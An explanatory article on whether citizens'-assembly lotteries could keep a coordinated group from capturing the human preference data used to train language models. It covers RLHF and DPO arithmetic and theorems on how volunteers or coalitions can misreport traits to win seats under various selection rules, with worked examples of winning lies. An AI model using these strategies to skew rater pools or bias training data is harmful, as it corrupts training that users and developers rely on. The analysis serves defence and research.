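# Can assembly lotteries stop a small group from capturing AI preference data?

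## How raters train a model and how an assembly lottery works

Sortition means choosing people for a public task by lottery. Its best-known modern form is the citizens' assembly, in which a panel of ordinary residents meets over several days to hear experts, deliberate and make recommendations on a policy question. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also let a few people judge on behalf of many others. They pay raters (also called annotators or labellers) to say which of several model outputs is better, then adjust the model to produce more of what the raters preferred.

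Whoever supplies a large part of those judgements has some control over the model, so a political movement, a company or a state might try to get its own people chosen as raters. Assembly organisers have a similar worry, and computer scientists have proved limits on how much a person or group can improve its chances of selection by lying when entering an assembly's lottery. Those limits depend on assumptions about who volunteers, how the draw works and what members do once seated, which may not hold when an AI developer uses the lottery to choose raters.

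### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Suppose someone asks a model whether a country should tax large inheritances. This question is the prompt, and the model writes two answers. Output A sets out the arguments on both sides, while output B argues for the tax. A rater reads both and picks A. A record of the prompt, the preferred output and the rejected output is a single item of preference data. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a comparison of ways to collect expert feedback, describes preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of feedback for tasks whose answers can't be verified automatically. A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring an output.

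Developers usually turn many such records into a trained model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026) describes four steps in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. First, raters rank outputs. Second, where several raters have judged the same outputs, the developer combines their judgements, for instance by majority. Third, the developer trains a reward model, a second AI model that scores any output. Fourth, the developer adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often.

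The classic kind of reward model uses a formula that bears the names of the statisticians Bradley and Terry. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two outputs, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give an even chance, and a gap of 1.1 gives A about three chances in four. Training adjusts the scores until the formula predicts the recorded choices as well as it can. If 60 out of 100 raters choose A, the even-handed answer on inheritance tax, the best-fitting gap is ln(60/40), or about 0.41 in favour of A. If ten of those sixty had chosen B instead, the gap would be zero, and the reward model would score balance no higher than advocacy. A real dataset spreads its ratings over thousands of different pairs, and the reward model applies what it has learned to prompts that no rater saw, so a slant in the ratings on some questions can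 affect its scores on others.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one. In the formula above, the score r of an output becomes β × log(p/p₀), where p is the probability that the model in training assigns to the output, p₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model assigns to it, and β is a constant that sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. The rest of the arithmetic stays the same, so a group that could bias a reward model could use the same false choices to bias a model trained with DPO.

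### Who supplies the judgements in 2026

The fullest public accounts of raters are several years old. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveys the documents five large developers have published about their models. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used about 40 contractors from the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. These raters ranked four to nine outputs at a time, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, so one person's ranking of nine outputs could yield 36 comparisons. Just over half of the raters were in South-East Asia, three quarters were under 35 and nine in ten had a degree. Anthropic's raters that year were all in the United States, came from Upwork and the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, and chose between two replies at each turn of a conversation. Anthropic published about 160,000 of the resulting comparisons. Neither company drew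 its raters by lot. If 40 raters do equal work, each supplies 2.5% of the data and a coalition of four supplies 10%.

Later documents contain much less about the raters, as Chalkidis complains, but they show that people still take part. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the company engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The company also trains on synthetic data, which other models generate. Its public notice on training lists ratings from people alongside Constitutional AI, in which a model judges outputs against written principles. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data and synthetic data from Gemini models among the material for the Gemini 3 Pro family. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra*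 (2026) is vaguer, stating that vendors and experienced professionals created some of the data and that earlier GPT models generated additional data.

How much of the feedback now comes from AI is not public, and none of these documents gives a proportion. Google and OpenAI published their two summaries because the EU's AI Act requires them. By early August 2026, some weeks before OpenAI published its summary for GPT-6 Astra, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group, had found 39 such summaries from various developers and graded 38 of them. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives typical marks of C for transparency and between C-minus and D for usefulness.

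NVIDIA publishes more of its recipes, which partly show how it mixes human and synthetic data. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) learned from 82,000 preference pairs, which included two open sets of human judgements, of about 10,000 and 40,000 pairs, and pairs generated by language models. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA trained a large language model as a judge on human preferences and some synthetic safety data, then had it compare every pair of outputs that the new model wrote for a prompt. Sixteen outputs to one prompt would make 120 comparisons. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), judges of this type, which reason in words before they score, are preferable because they generalise better than Bradley–Terry models and are harder for the model in training to game.

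Raters can therefore keep their influence even as the share of AI feedback rises. When an AI judge has learned from human comparisons, a few tens of thousands of human choices can shape a far larger number of machine choices, and a bias in the human choices can carry over. But under Constitutional AI, more of the influence lies with whoever writes the principles, so a coalition that had taken over the raters would gain less.

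### The two stages of an assembly lottery

Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia (2023) explain in *Mini-Public Selection* how organisers usually fill an assembly. Unlike jury service, taking part is voluntary, so organisers first invite thousands of randomly chosen people to volunteer. Those who accept form the pool, of size n. A lottery then draws the panel, of size k, from the pool.

The pool is almost never representative of the public, because some people volunteer more readily than others. Organisers correct for this with quotas. They choose features such as age group, education or attitude to the topic, and set a minimum and maximum number of seats for each category within a feature. Flanigan and colleagues give the example of a climate change assembly with 100 seats. In their example, 18% of the public are "not very concerned" about the climate, so the organisers require between 16 and 20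 such people on the panel. People who care little about climate change also tend not to volunteer to discuss it, and they make up only 5% of the pool.

In a pool of 1,000, that is 50 people. A plain lottery would give everyone a selection probability (the chance of ending up on the panel) of 100/1,000, or 10%. The 50 unconcerned volunteers would then hold five seats on average, but the quota requires at least sixteen. A group's average number of seats is the sum of its members' selection probabilities, so any lottery that gives all 1,000 people a 10% chance must sometimes draw five or fewer unconcerned members, which breaks the quota. To fill the minimum of sixteen seats, the lottery has to give these 50 people an average chance of 32%. That leaves 84 seats for the other 950, an average chance of about 8.8%.

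The same reasoning works for any feature. If a group makes up a fraction a of the pool and must have a fraction b of the panel, the average selection probability of its members is

(k/n) × (b/a)

The first factor is the chance everyone would have in a plain lottery, and the second measures how scarce the group is in the pool compared with the share of panel seats it is due. Members of scarcer groups are more likely to be selected, so a volunteer with an ordinary profile has a motive to claim a rare one. The lie may be hard to catch, because people report their own features and no register records attitudes. The theorems on manipulation bound how much a volunteer can gain from such a lie.

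Quotas set a panel's average makeup on some traits and leave everything else open. The number of ways to choose 100 people from 1,000 has 140 digits. A selection algorithm in effect assigns a probability to each of those panels, with zero for any panel that breaks a quota. A person's chance of selection is the sum of the probabilities of all the panels that include them. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) presents algorithms that make people's chances as close to equal as the quotas allow. By the time it was published, organisers had used one of these algorithms to select more than 40 assemblies.

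Quotas also don't directly ensure proportional representation on features that nobody records. If everyone invited accepted, a plain lottery would represent every group in proportion, including groups the organisers hadn't thought of. Flanigan and colleagues give the imaginary example of the 8% of citizens whose politics were influenced by Bruce Springsteen's lyrics. When people can decline, this protection weakens. An algorithm can restore it for a group only if, among people with the same recorded features, members of the group are as likely to volunteer as everyone else. A coalition that sets out to influence a model doesn't meet this condition, because its members sign up for a shared reason that no form asks about.

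### What raters are for, and what would count as capture

Whether a group has too much influence depends on what the raters are there to do. Coyne distinguishes three possible roles for them.

On the *extension* account, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. OpenAI's researchers described InstructGPT this way, as "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Raters capture such a system if they teach the model something its designers do not want. Population shares are irrelevant to whether this has happened, and a lottery would be an odd defence, since designers can check a sample of the work and overrule it.

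On the *evidence* account, the designers learn something from the raters. This may be a fact, such as whether a model gave the right dose of a medicine. If ten pharmacists outweigh ninety laypeople on that question and are right, they have not captured the process. A coordinated group captures it by moving the verdict away from the truth. The group can do this more easily than its size would imply, because the case for trusting a majority (Condorcet's jury theorem) assumes that people judge independently. Fifty raters who follow one instruction provide about as much evidence as one rater. The evidence may instead concern what a community thinks, such as whether it finds certain song lyrics offensive. The ratings then work like a poll, and a group's proper weight is its share of the community.

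On the *authority* account, raters have standing to decide. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions give the developer reason to act even when it disagrees. A lone contractor has no such standing, but a group might acquire it if its members were a random or representative selection of the population and the developer agreed to be bound. The developer could submit to the raters' authority even though it hires them and writes their instructions. Coyne points out that governments set up independent agencies and then submit to them, but concedes that developers seldom give such consent explicitly. Capture on this account is usurpation, because a group exercises power that belongs to others, even if the resulting model is accurate and pleasant to use. A developer can also usurp that power by recruiting a representative panel and then dropping the members who disagree with it.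 This takes back the panel's authority, and Coyne calls a mixture of authority and extension flatly inconsistent.

Under both the polling version of the evidence account and the authority account, a group captures a model when it steers what the model learns far beyond its share of the population the raters represent. Sincere enthusiasts who flood the pool can capture a model just as impostors can. Not every imbalance is capture, because quotas themselves allow a range (16 to 20 seats in the climate example). The definition also applies only to some questions. Coyne would leave a model's tone to its designers and treat dosage as a question of fact, but would consult community standards on offensiveness and give raters authority over whether a model takes sides in political controversies. An assembly lottery has most to offer on the last two kinds of question.

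A group's influence there passes through three links: who enters the pool, who is drawn, and what the drawn raters do to the model. Each can enlarge or shrink it, and the effects multiply:

influence/population share = (pool share/population share) × (panel share/pool share) × (influence/panel share)

Influence here means the group's share of the say over what the model learns, which has no standard measure. The theorems on lying concern the middle ratio, and so does a trial in which researchers ran an assembly lottery on real rater data. The first ratio has gone wrong in an actual assembly. Flanigan and colleagues recount that between 2017 and 2018, an employee who was supposed to follow the recruitment procedure for the Irish Citizens' Assembly brought in seven members through personal connections. No safeguard against false answers on a form would have stopped this. The first ratio could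 be much worse for raters. Suppose a movement with 0.1% of the population answers an open call so eagerly that it makes up 5% of the pool, which makes the first ratio 50. If the draw then treats its members like everyone else, and training gives each panel member equal weight, the movement's share of influence will be fifty times its share of the population, without any of its members lying.

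## What a person can gain by lying to the lottery

Quotas give people from scarce groups a better chance of a seat than everyone else, and organisers often rely solely on volunteers to report which group they belong to. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) is the first study of how much a volunteer can gain by lying about their group. Its opening example is a ten-seat panel on climate policy.

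In the example, 20% of the population are less concerned about climate change and 80% are more concerned, so the organisers reserve two seats for the less concerned and eight for the more concerned. They write to 1,000 households, and 100 people volunteer, only four of whom are less concerned. Flanigan and colleagues based this skew on a real assembly.

An honest volunteer who is more concerned competes with 95 others for eight seats and has a selection probability of 8/96, or about 8%. If only this person lies and claims to be less concerned, five people compete for the two reserved seats, and the liar's chance rises to 2/5, or 40%. The chances of the four people who really are less concerned fall from 50% to 40% each, so together they hold an average of 1.6 reserved seats instead of both.

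Real assemblies do ask about attitudes. Climate Assembly UK sent out 30,000 letters and drew its 110 members from the people who replied, using attitude to climate change as one of seven selection criteria. About 14% of the UK population were "not very" or "not at all" concerned. The organisers gave this group 19 seats, about three more than its share, because they over-sampled groups that were very small or likely to drop out.

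Evidence of actual lying is anecdotal. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) reports organisers' accounts that people who misreport tend to claim membership of more marginalised groups, which usually means groups that seldom volunteer. They favour traits that are hard to verify. They mostly seem to act alone, though Baharav and Flanigan think this may change if assemblies become more politically important.

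### Why a representative lottery always rewards some lie

The climate calculation assumes only that people who give the same answers have the same chance of selection, and that the panel has two less concerned members and eight more concerned ones. Any lottery that meets these two conditions gives the same 8% and 40%. Organisers could remove the incentive to lie by dropping the quota, which would give everyone a 10% chance, but the panel would then have an average of 0.4 members who are less concerned, instead of two. Organisers face this choice between an incentive to lie and an unrepresentative panel whenever the pool doesn't mirror the population.

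Lying stops helping only when enough people do it, because each additional liar makes the two reserved seats harder to win. In the climate example, the sixteenth liar still gains slightly, but a seventeenth would lose. With sixteen liars, 20 people are listed on the forms as less concerned and 80 as more concerned, as in the population, and everyone has a 10% chance of a seat. The four people who really are less concerned then hold 0.4 seats on average, the same as they would have had with no quota.

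A larger pool can reduce the gain from lying, depending on who joins. If the pool grows tenfold with the same mix, it has 40 less concerned people and 960 more concerned people. A more concerned volunteer then has a 0.8% chance of selection by answering honestly and a 4.9% chance by lying, so the gain falls from 32 percentage points to four. But if all 900 newcomers are more concerned, the liar still joins a group of four and has a 40% chance.

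### Three measures of manipulability

A person may lie to get a seat, to keep someone else out, or to win more seats for people of a certain kind. Flanigan and colleagues define a separate measure for each motive. Let πᵢ be person i's selection probability when everyone is honest, and πᵢ′ be that probability after a coalition C of c members lies.

- Internal manipulability is the most by which the coalition can raise the chance of one of its own members: the maximum of πᵢ′ − πᵢ over people i in C.
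- External manipulability is the most by which it can lower the chance of someone outside it: the maximum of πᵢ − πᵢ′ over people i not in C.
- Composition manipulability is the most seats it can gain, on average, for people who share some true feature value v: the maximum over v of the sum of πᵢ′ − πᵢ, taken over everyone whose true value is v.

Each measure also takes the maximum over all coalitions of size c and all the lies they could tell. For a single liar in the climate example, internal manipulability is about 32 percentage points and external manipulability is 10 points. Composition manipulability is 0.4 seats, because the more concerned hold 8.4 seats on average instead of 8.

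Internal manipulability counts only the coalition's best-placed member, and the others may sacrifice their own chances. If a coalition of two has one person from each group and they swap answers, the less concerned group still appears to have four members. The impostor then has a 50% chance instead of 40%, while the accomplice's chance drops from 50% to 8%.

The definitions pessimistically assume that lying carries no penalty, that a liar can claim any combination of features, and that the coalition knows the selection rule, the quotas and the features of everyone in the pool. Flanigan and colleagues find most of this realistic, since population figures come from the census and organisers publish their algorithms for transparency. They concede that knowledge of the whole pool is "somewhat adversarial", because volunteers fill in their forms at the same time, but a coalition could make a good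 guess from the pools of earlier assemblies. An AI developer could make the best lie harder to find by keeping its quotas and its pool of raters secret, though a liar needs only a rough idea of which groups seldom sign up to tell a crude lie.

A less pessimistic assumption is that the coalition's members are already in the pool, so they change their answers but the number of volunteers stays at n. The three measures therefore leave out the influence a movement gains by signing up its supporters.

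### How one liar can be certain of a seat

When the quotas cover a single feature, they determine everyone's chances, so the choice of lottery rule makes no difference. With several features, many sets of chances can satisfy the quotas, and the rule picks one. Leximin raises the lowest selection probability in the pool as far as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) lists it among a family of algorithms that organisers now use widely. Another rule, Nash welfare, maximises the product of everyone's selection probabilities. Both rules are meant to be fair to volunteers, but Flanigan and colleagues proved that under either one, a single person can go from no chance of selection to a guaranteed seat by lying, however large the pool.

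Their proof uses two abstract features, each with the values 0 and 1. To make it concrete, suppose a panel of ten needs five city and five country residents, and also five graduates and five non-graduates. The pool of 1,000 contains 200 city graduates, 200 country non-graduates, 600 city non-graduates and no country graduates. City residents on the panel are either graduates or non-graduates, and graduates on the panel live either in the city or in the country, so

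city graduates + city non-graduates = 5

city graduates + country graduates = 5

Subtracting one line from the other shows that the panel must have equal numbers of city non-graduates and country graduates. The pool has no country graduates, so under any rule there is no chance of selection for the 600 city non-graduates, who are a majority of the volunteers.

One of these 600 now claims to be a country graduate. If q is the liar's selection probability, the remaining 599 city non-graduates can share a total probability of exactly q, or q/599 each. These are the lowest chances in the pool, and Leximin maximizes the lowest chances. It can only raise them by raising q, so it raises q to 1, and the liar is certain to be selected.

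| Group, as reported | Chance if everyone is honest | Chance after one lie, under Leximin or Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 200 city graduates | 2.5% | 2% |
| 200 country non-graduates | 2.5% | 2% |
| City non-graduates (600, then 599) | 0% | 0.17% |
| Country graduate (the liar) | – | 100% |

Maximising Nash welfare also sets q at 1. Maximising the product of the probabilities is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms, which here is 600 log q + 400 log(5 − q), plus a constant. That sum rises until q = 3, but q is a probability and cannot exceed 1.

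Neither calculation depends on the pool being small. In a pool of a million people with the same proportions, the liar would still be sure of a seat. Requiring every panel to meet the quotas exactly would not help, because each panel would contain the liar, one of the 599, four city graduates and four country non-graduates. Baharav and Flanigan call groups like the city non-graduates and the country graduates "linked-fate", because neither can have seats without the other. They say Leximin has this weakness because it "raises low probabilities without regard for high probabilities".

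Coalitions can exploit the same link. For any c smaller than k/2, Flanigan and colleagues construct a pool in which c liars are all certain to get seats and the panel's composition shifts by c seats. With ten seats and four liars, for example, the pool could hold 50 city graduates, 50 country non-graduates and 900 city non-graduates, four of whom claim to be country graduates. These four make up 0.4% of the pool but take 40% of the panel, filling four of the five country seats. City residents also hold the five city seats, so a panel that looks evenly balanced on paper is 90% urban.

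### Rules under which the gain shrinks

The remedy that Flanigan and colleagues propose is to penalise high probabilities directly. Their p-norm rules start from k/n, the chance everyone would have in a plain lottery, and choose the selection probabilities that minimise

the sum over everyone in the pool of |πᵢ − k/n|^p

for some fixed p greater than 1. With p = 2 the rule adds up squared gaps. As p rises, the largest gaps dominate the sum, and in the limit, which mathematicians call the ∞-norm, only the single largest gap counts.

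In the same pool of 1,000, where one person falsely claims to be a country graduate, Leximin gives the liar a 100% chance of being selected. The 2-norm rule would reduce that to 4.9% and the ∞-norm rule to 2.5%, but the ∞-norm rule would leave each of the 599 honest city non-graduates with about a 1 in 24,000 chance.

The general theorem is that under a p-norm rule, internal and external manipulability are at most of order

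k / n^(1 − 1/p)

and composition manipulability is at most c times that. "Of order" means up to a constant factor that doesn't depend on n. For p = 2 the bound falls with the square root of the pool size, so halving it takes four times as many volunteers. As p grows, it approaches k/n, and doubling the pool is enough. The theorem allows large coalitions, up to a fixed fraction of the pool.

It holds only for pools that satisfy an assumption called pool richness. The pool must contain a set of feature vectors such that people with those vectors could meet the representation targets by themselves, and each vector must belong to a sizeable share of the pool (more than k/n by a fixed margin κ*). The pool with the false country graduate qualifies, since city graduates and country non-graduates each make up a fifth of it and could fill a balanced panel together.

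The proof starts from the fact that the targets can be met by giving all the probability to members of those large groups. A group with at least κ*n members shares at most k seats, so no individual's chance exceeds k/(κ*n). If a coalition of at most κn people lies, with κ smaller than κ*, each large group still has at least (κ* − κ)n other members. The organisers could keep each group's total probability the same and spread it over those members, and nobody's chance would exceed k/((κ* − κ)n). So an assignment with no high probabilities exists both before and after the lie. The p-norm rule may choose a different assignment, but only one that scores at least as well on the p-norm, which limits its highest probability to roughly n^(1/p) times the highest in the assignment just described. If nobody's chance is high before or after the lie, the lie can't have changed anyone's chance by much.

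The constant matters in practice. In the proof it is 1/(κ* − κ) + 2, or about 7.3 for one liar in the pool of 1,000. The ∞-norm bound is then 7.3%, while the actual gain is 2.5 points. The 2-norm bound is over 200%, so it rules out nothing. It would drop below 100% only in a pool of about 5,000. The bounds also depend heavily on the number of volunteers per seat. If an AI developer drew 1,000 raters from 10,000 applicants, k/n would be 10%, the same as for the small climate panel, and the ∞-norm bound would be no tighter despite the larger pool. The 2-norm bound would be looser, because k would be larger by a greater factor than the square root of n.

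No selection rule can always keep the gain from lying below the order of k/n. Flanigan and colleagues prove this with an example in which one feature splits the population in half but the pool into seven-eighths and one-eighth. Under any rule, members of the common group have a 4/7 × k/n chance of selection and members of the scarce group have a 4 × k/n chance. In a large pool, one person who falsely claims to belong to the scarce group therefore gains about 3.4 × k/n. If 5n/64 people, about 8% of the pool, make that false claim together, the chance for honest members of the scarce group falls from 4 × k/n to about 2.5 × k/n.

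### When a pool is rich enough

Without pool richness, there is almost no limit on how much a person can gain by lying. De Azevedo and Gölz describe a panel of k people that needs k − 1 urban members and one rural member, drawn from a pool of n volunteers, of whom k are urban and the rest rural. If k is 30 and n is 1,000, the 970 rural volunteers compete for one seat, and each has a 0.1% chance. A rural volunteer who claims to be urban competes with 30 others for 29 seats and has a 94% chance. These odds hold under any selection rule that gives people with identical answers the same chance, and recruiting more rural volunteers widens the gap.

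Flanigan and colleagues expect real pools to be rich when organisers recruit by sending letters to randomly chosen households. Each combination of features should then make up a roughly constant share of the pool, so every group grows as the organisers send more letters. They couldn't test this, since each assembly provides a pool of only one size. The argument also depends on the random letters. When anyone can sign up, as on many sites for online work, a developer who doubles the pool may enlarge only the groups that were already common.

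Even with random letters, pools of the usual size can fail the condition, which requires more people who match on every feature than the panel has seats. At least two of the eight real pools that Flanigan and colleagues used in their experiments fail it. One, from the American organisation Healthy Democracy, had 239 volunteers with 202 different feature vectors, for a panel of 30. Two groups of 31 identical people would leave only 177 volunteers to cover the other 200 vectors, so at most one group can be large enough, and a panel drawn from that group alone would represent nobody else. The same arithmetic excludes a pool of 161 volunteers with 92 vectors and 44 seats. For such assemblies, the theorem describes what would happen if the pool grew, but gives no guarantee at its current size.

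### What happened in eight real pools

The eight pools came from four organisations and ranged from 161 to 1,727 volunteers, for panels of 20 to 110. Finding the best possible lie takes too much computation because the number of feature vectors to try grows exponentially with the number of features, so Flanigan and colleagues measured what a single volunteer could gain with three simpler strategies. In the first, the volunteer gives at most one false answer, choosing whichever helps most. In the second, the volunteer claims the value most underrepresented in the pool for every feature. In the third, the volunteer copies the feature vector with the highest selection probability in the honest pool. To see the effect of pool size, the researchers duplicated each pool until it held at least 100 people per seat.

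Under the 2-norm and ∞-norm rules, the gain from one well-chosen false answer fell quickly as the number of copies grew, but under Leximin and Nash welfare it stayed high. The failure in the two-feature proof therefore also occurs outside the proof, and a liar can exploit it by changing a single answer.

Claiming the most underrepresented value of every trait also still worked against Leximin and Nash welfare in large pools. Flanigan and colleagues regard this strategy as the most likely in practice because it requires no access to the algorithm and only a rough knowledge of who volunteers. People with less education, for example, are often scarce among volunteers. The organiser of a coalition could explain the strategy to every member in one message. It doesn't always work, and in two of the eight pools it would have harmed nearly everyone who tried it.

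Imitating the profile with the best chance of selection became less effective as the pool grew, even under Leximin, because the liar joins a group of real people that grows each time the pool is duplicated. But nobody in any of the eight original pools had the most underrepresented value of every feature, so a liar who claims that combination, like the false country graduate, shares the resulting seats with no one. Uniqueness is weak evidence of a lie, since many honest volunteers in real pools also have unique profiles (202 different vectors among 239 volunteers), though organisers could easily check the data before the draw for people who have both a unique profile and a selection probability near 100%.

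The experiment enlarged pools by duplicating them, which keeps every group's share the same, as the theory assumes. Flanigan and colleagues conclude that even doubling current pools would substantially reduce manipulability, and this follows if the new volunteers resemble the old ones. They tested only one liar at a time, so only the theorems support the results for coalitions.

Self-selection bias, the tendency of some groups to volunteer more than others, predicted much of the variation between pools. For each feature value, Flanigan and colleagues divided its share of the population by its share of the pool, then subtracted the smallest of these ratios from the largest. In the climate example, the ratios are 20/4 = 5 for the less concerned and 80/96 = 0.83 for the more concerned, a difference of 4.2. In the real pools, the difference ranged from 3.2 to 15.3. Under the ∞-norm rule, it closely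 matched the gain from one false answer, expressed as a multiple of k/n. As a rough guide, a liar in a pool with a difference of 6 and 100 volunteers per seat could raise their chance of selection by about six percentage points.

Organisers can reduce the bias by recruiting in a more targeted way or by dropping the quotas on the most skewed features. The researchers simulated both in a pool of 312 volunteers from the Sortition Foundation, a British organiser of assemblies. Manipulability fell quickly under every rule except Leximin, which remained vulnerable until hardly any bias was left. But the most skewed features are also the ones on which a panel would be least representative without quotas. If people with some political attitudes rarely sign up, a developer who wanted raters with a range of attitudes could have to choose between an unrepresentative panel and a quota on one of the easiest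 features to lie about.

The p-norm results are also limited to lotteries that meet their targets on average, as de Azevedo and Gölz point out, whereas organisers usually require every panel to meet the quotas. The version that Flanigan and colleagues analyse can miss a target by as many seats as there are features, or up to seven seats out of 30 for the Healthy Democracy panel. They expected the rules to compare in much the same way under strict quotas, but warned that strict quotas might make the worst cases much worse. Baharav and Flanigan later tested the most-underrepresented strategy under strict quotas, using Maximin, a close relative of Leximin that raises only the lowest probability. Doubling the pool left Maximin just as manipulable. In one pool, the quotas guaranteed someone a seat whatever rule the lottery followed.

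The 2-norm and ∞-norm rules guard against liars but also disadvantage honest volunteers. In all eight pools, both rules gave at least one person no chance of selection. An assembly organiser would find that hard to defend to someone who had answered an invitation to take part. A developer might care less about the individual, since nobody is entitled to a job rating chatbots, but the excluded people may have something in common. In the pool with the false country graduate, the 599 honest city non-graduates would together hold 0.025 of the ten seats under the ∞-norm rule, so a model trained on that panel's ratings would learn almost nothing from most of the people who volunteered. Baharav and Flanigan therefore designed Goldilocks, a rule that penalises very low chances as well as very high ones.

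## Lotteries that avoid both very high and very low chances

The p-norm rules leave some volunteers with no chance of a seat, even under strict quotas. Minimax, which is essentially the ∞-norm rule, makes the highest selection probability as low as possible. When Baharav and Flanigan tested it on nine real pools with strict quotas, it left at least one volunteer with no measurable chance of a seat in eight of them. They also proved that this can happen even when nobody lies and many volunteers share each feature vector in the pool, so recruiting a bigger pool doesn't solve the problem.

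Such exclusions conflict with the goal of making selection probabilities as equal as possible, which *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) calls a core normative principle of sortition.

### Penalising both extremes

Goldilocks considers every lottery over panels that meet the quotas and picks the one whose selection probabilities π minimise

max(π)/(k/n) + γ × (k/n)/min(π)

Here max(π) and min(π) are the highest and lowest selection probabilities in the pool, and k/n is the average. The ratio max(π)/(k/n) measures how far the luckiest person is above the average, and keeping it low limits the large chances that reward lying. The ratio (k/n)/min(π) measures how far the unluckiest person is below the average. It becomes infinite if anyone has no chance, so Goldilocks gives everyone some chance if the quotas allow it.

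The constant γ sets the balance between avoiding very high chances and avoiding very low ones. With γ = 0 the rule is Minimax, and with a very large γ it behaves like Maximin. Baharav and Flanigan mostly use γ = 1, which penalizes a chance of ten times the average and a chance of a tenth of the average equally.

In the pool of 1,000 with the false country graduate, the quotas tie the liar to 599 honest city non-graduates, whose chances of a seat add up to exactly the liar's chance, q. The average chance is 1%, so Goldilocks minimises 100q + 5.99/q, which is smallest when q is 24.5%. This is between Leximin's 100% and the ∞-norm rule's 2.5%, and it gives each of the 599 a chance of 0.04%. Under every rule the liar is 599 times as likely to be seated as each of these honest volunteers, because the quotas fix that ratio. Goldilocks sets the liar's chance at the average multiplied by √599 (about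 24.5), and each honest volunteer's chance at the average divided by √599.

Baharav and Flanigan prove that a simpler objective, max(π) − γ × min(π), can't be relied on to strike this balance for any value of γ. Halving an already tiny minimum chance barely changes the difference between the maximum and minimum, but it doubles their ratio.

### Small groups and tied seats

Sometimes a high chance is unavoidable. Suppose a panel of 30 must include exactly one farmer, and only two of the 1,000 volunteers are farmers. Any lottery that treats the two farmers alike gives each a 50% chance of selection. If another volunteer falsely claims to be a farmer, their chance rises from 2.9% to 33%. To reduce the liar's chance, the organisers would have to recruit more farmers or drop the quota.

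The choice of lottery rule matters when the quotas link the number of seats two groups get, and a coalition can create such a link on purpose. For example, a pool of 10,000 might contain 5,000 city graduates and 5,000 country non-graduates. The ten-seat panel must have five city and five country residents, and five graduates and five non-graduates. If everyone is honest, Leximin and Goldilocks both give each person a 0.1% chance of selection.

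Suppose 101 of the city graduates lie. A ringleader claims to be a country graduate, and 100 accomplices claim to be city non-graduates. Any valid panel needs equal numbers of these two types, so the ringleader's chance of selection is always 100 times that of each accomplice. Leximin raises the accomplices' chances to match the lowest chances elsewhere in the pool, as it would for honest people, which raises the ringleader's chance to 9.8%. Goldilocks gives the ringleader a 1% chance, ten times the average, and each accomplice a 0.01% chance, a tenth of the average.

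Under Goldilocks, the accomplices give up most of their chances of selection. The 101 liars would hold 0.02 seats in total on average, compared with 0.1 if they had been honest, so the scheme would suit only a coalition that wanted one particular person on the panel. Under Leximin, they would hold about 0.2 seats, so the group as a whole would gain too.

### What Goldilocks guarantees

Let n_min be the size of the smallest feature-vector group in the honest pool, counting only vectors that somebody has. Baharav and Flanigan prove that with γ = 1, internal manipulability (the most by which c liars can raise one member's chance) is at most of order

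max{√c/n, 1/(n_min − c)}

as long as c ≤ n_min − k and every honest volunteer could sit on at least one valid panel. The term √c/n covers tied seats, and 1/(n_min − c) covers small groups. "Of order" here also hides factors that depend on the panel size k.

The restriction on c keeps the coalition from emptying a group. If c people leave a group of at least k + c by lying, at least k remain, which is enough to fill the whole panel. Every mix of people that could form a valid panel before the lie can therefore still form one afterwards. A larger coalition could leave too few people of some type to meet the quotas, and honest volunteers might then have no valid panel to sit on.

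The proof compares Goldilocks with a reasonably even lottery. For each volunteer in the honest pool, the proof selects one valid panel that includes them. The lottery then draws one of these n panels at random, so everyone has a chance of at least 1/n. No one's chance needs to exceed k/n_min, because each group has at least n_min members to share at most k seats.

After the lie, some liars may have feature vectors that nobody had before. A new lottery can add a panel for each of these liars, chosen with a small probability z, and use the old lottery the rest of the time. Each of them then has a chance of at least z, but one person might appear on all the new panels and have a chance of about c × z. Setting z to 1/(n√c) makes the lowest chance about 1/(n√c) and the highest about √c/n, so the ratio of the highest chance to 1/n and the ratio of 1/n to the lowest are both about √c. Goldilocks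 minimises the sum of these two ratios, so neither can be more than twice the larger ratio in the new lottery.

Baharav and Flanigan prove that the gain under Leximin is at least of order c/n in some pools. The difference from √c/n matters most when the coalition is a fixed share of the pool. Suppose the ringleader's coalition stays at about 1% while the pool grows from 10,000 to 100,000 and then to a million. The ringleader's chance stays at 9.8% under Leximin but falls from 1% to 0.32% and then to 0.1% under Goldilocks. A larger pool therefore helps under Goldilocks even if the number of liars grows with it, though the ringleader's advantage over an average volunteer still rises from tenfold to a hundredfold.

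No rule can do much better than Goldilocks without giving somebody a lower chance. If a rule guarantees everyone a chance of order z after c people have lied, then in some pools the liars can gain at least order c × z. Goldilocks reaches this limit at z = 1/(n√c) when the smallest group is a fixed share of the pool and the coalition doesn't use up nearly all of it.

The bound on seats is weaker. It is c times the bound on one person's gain, plus the width of the widest quota range. It stops shrinking once the coalition grows as fast as n^(2/3), which is 10,000 people in a pool of a million. From that point, the bound can't rule out a coalition taking the whole panel. Baharav and Flanigan think it unlikely that so many people would collude, but their evidence comes from assemblies, and a movement recruiting for paid online work might find it easier to organize that many.

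### Too few people who match

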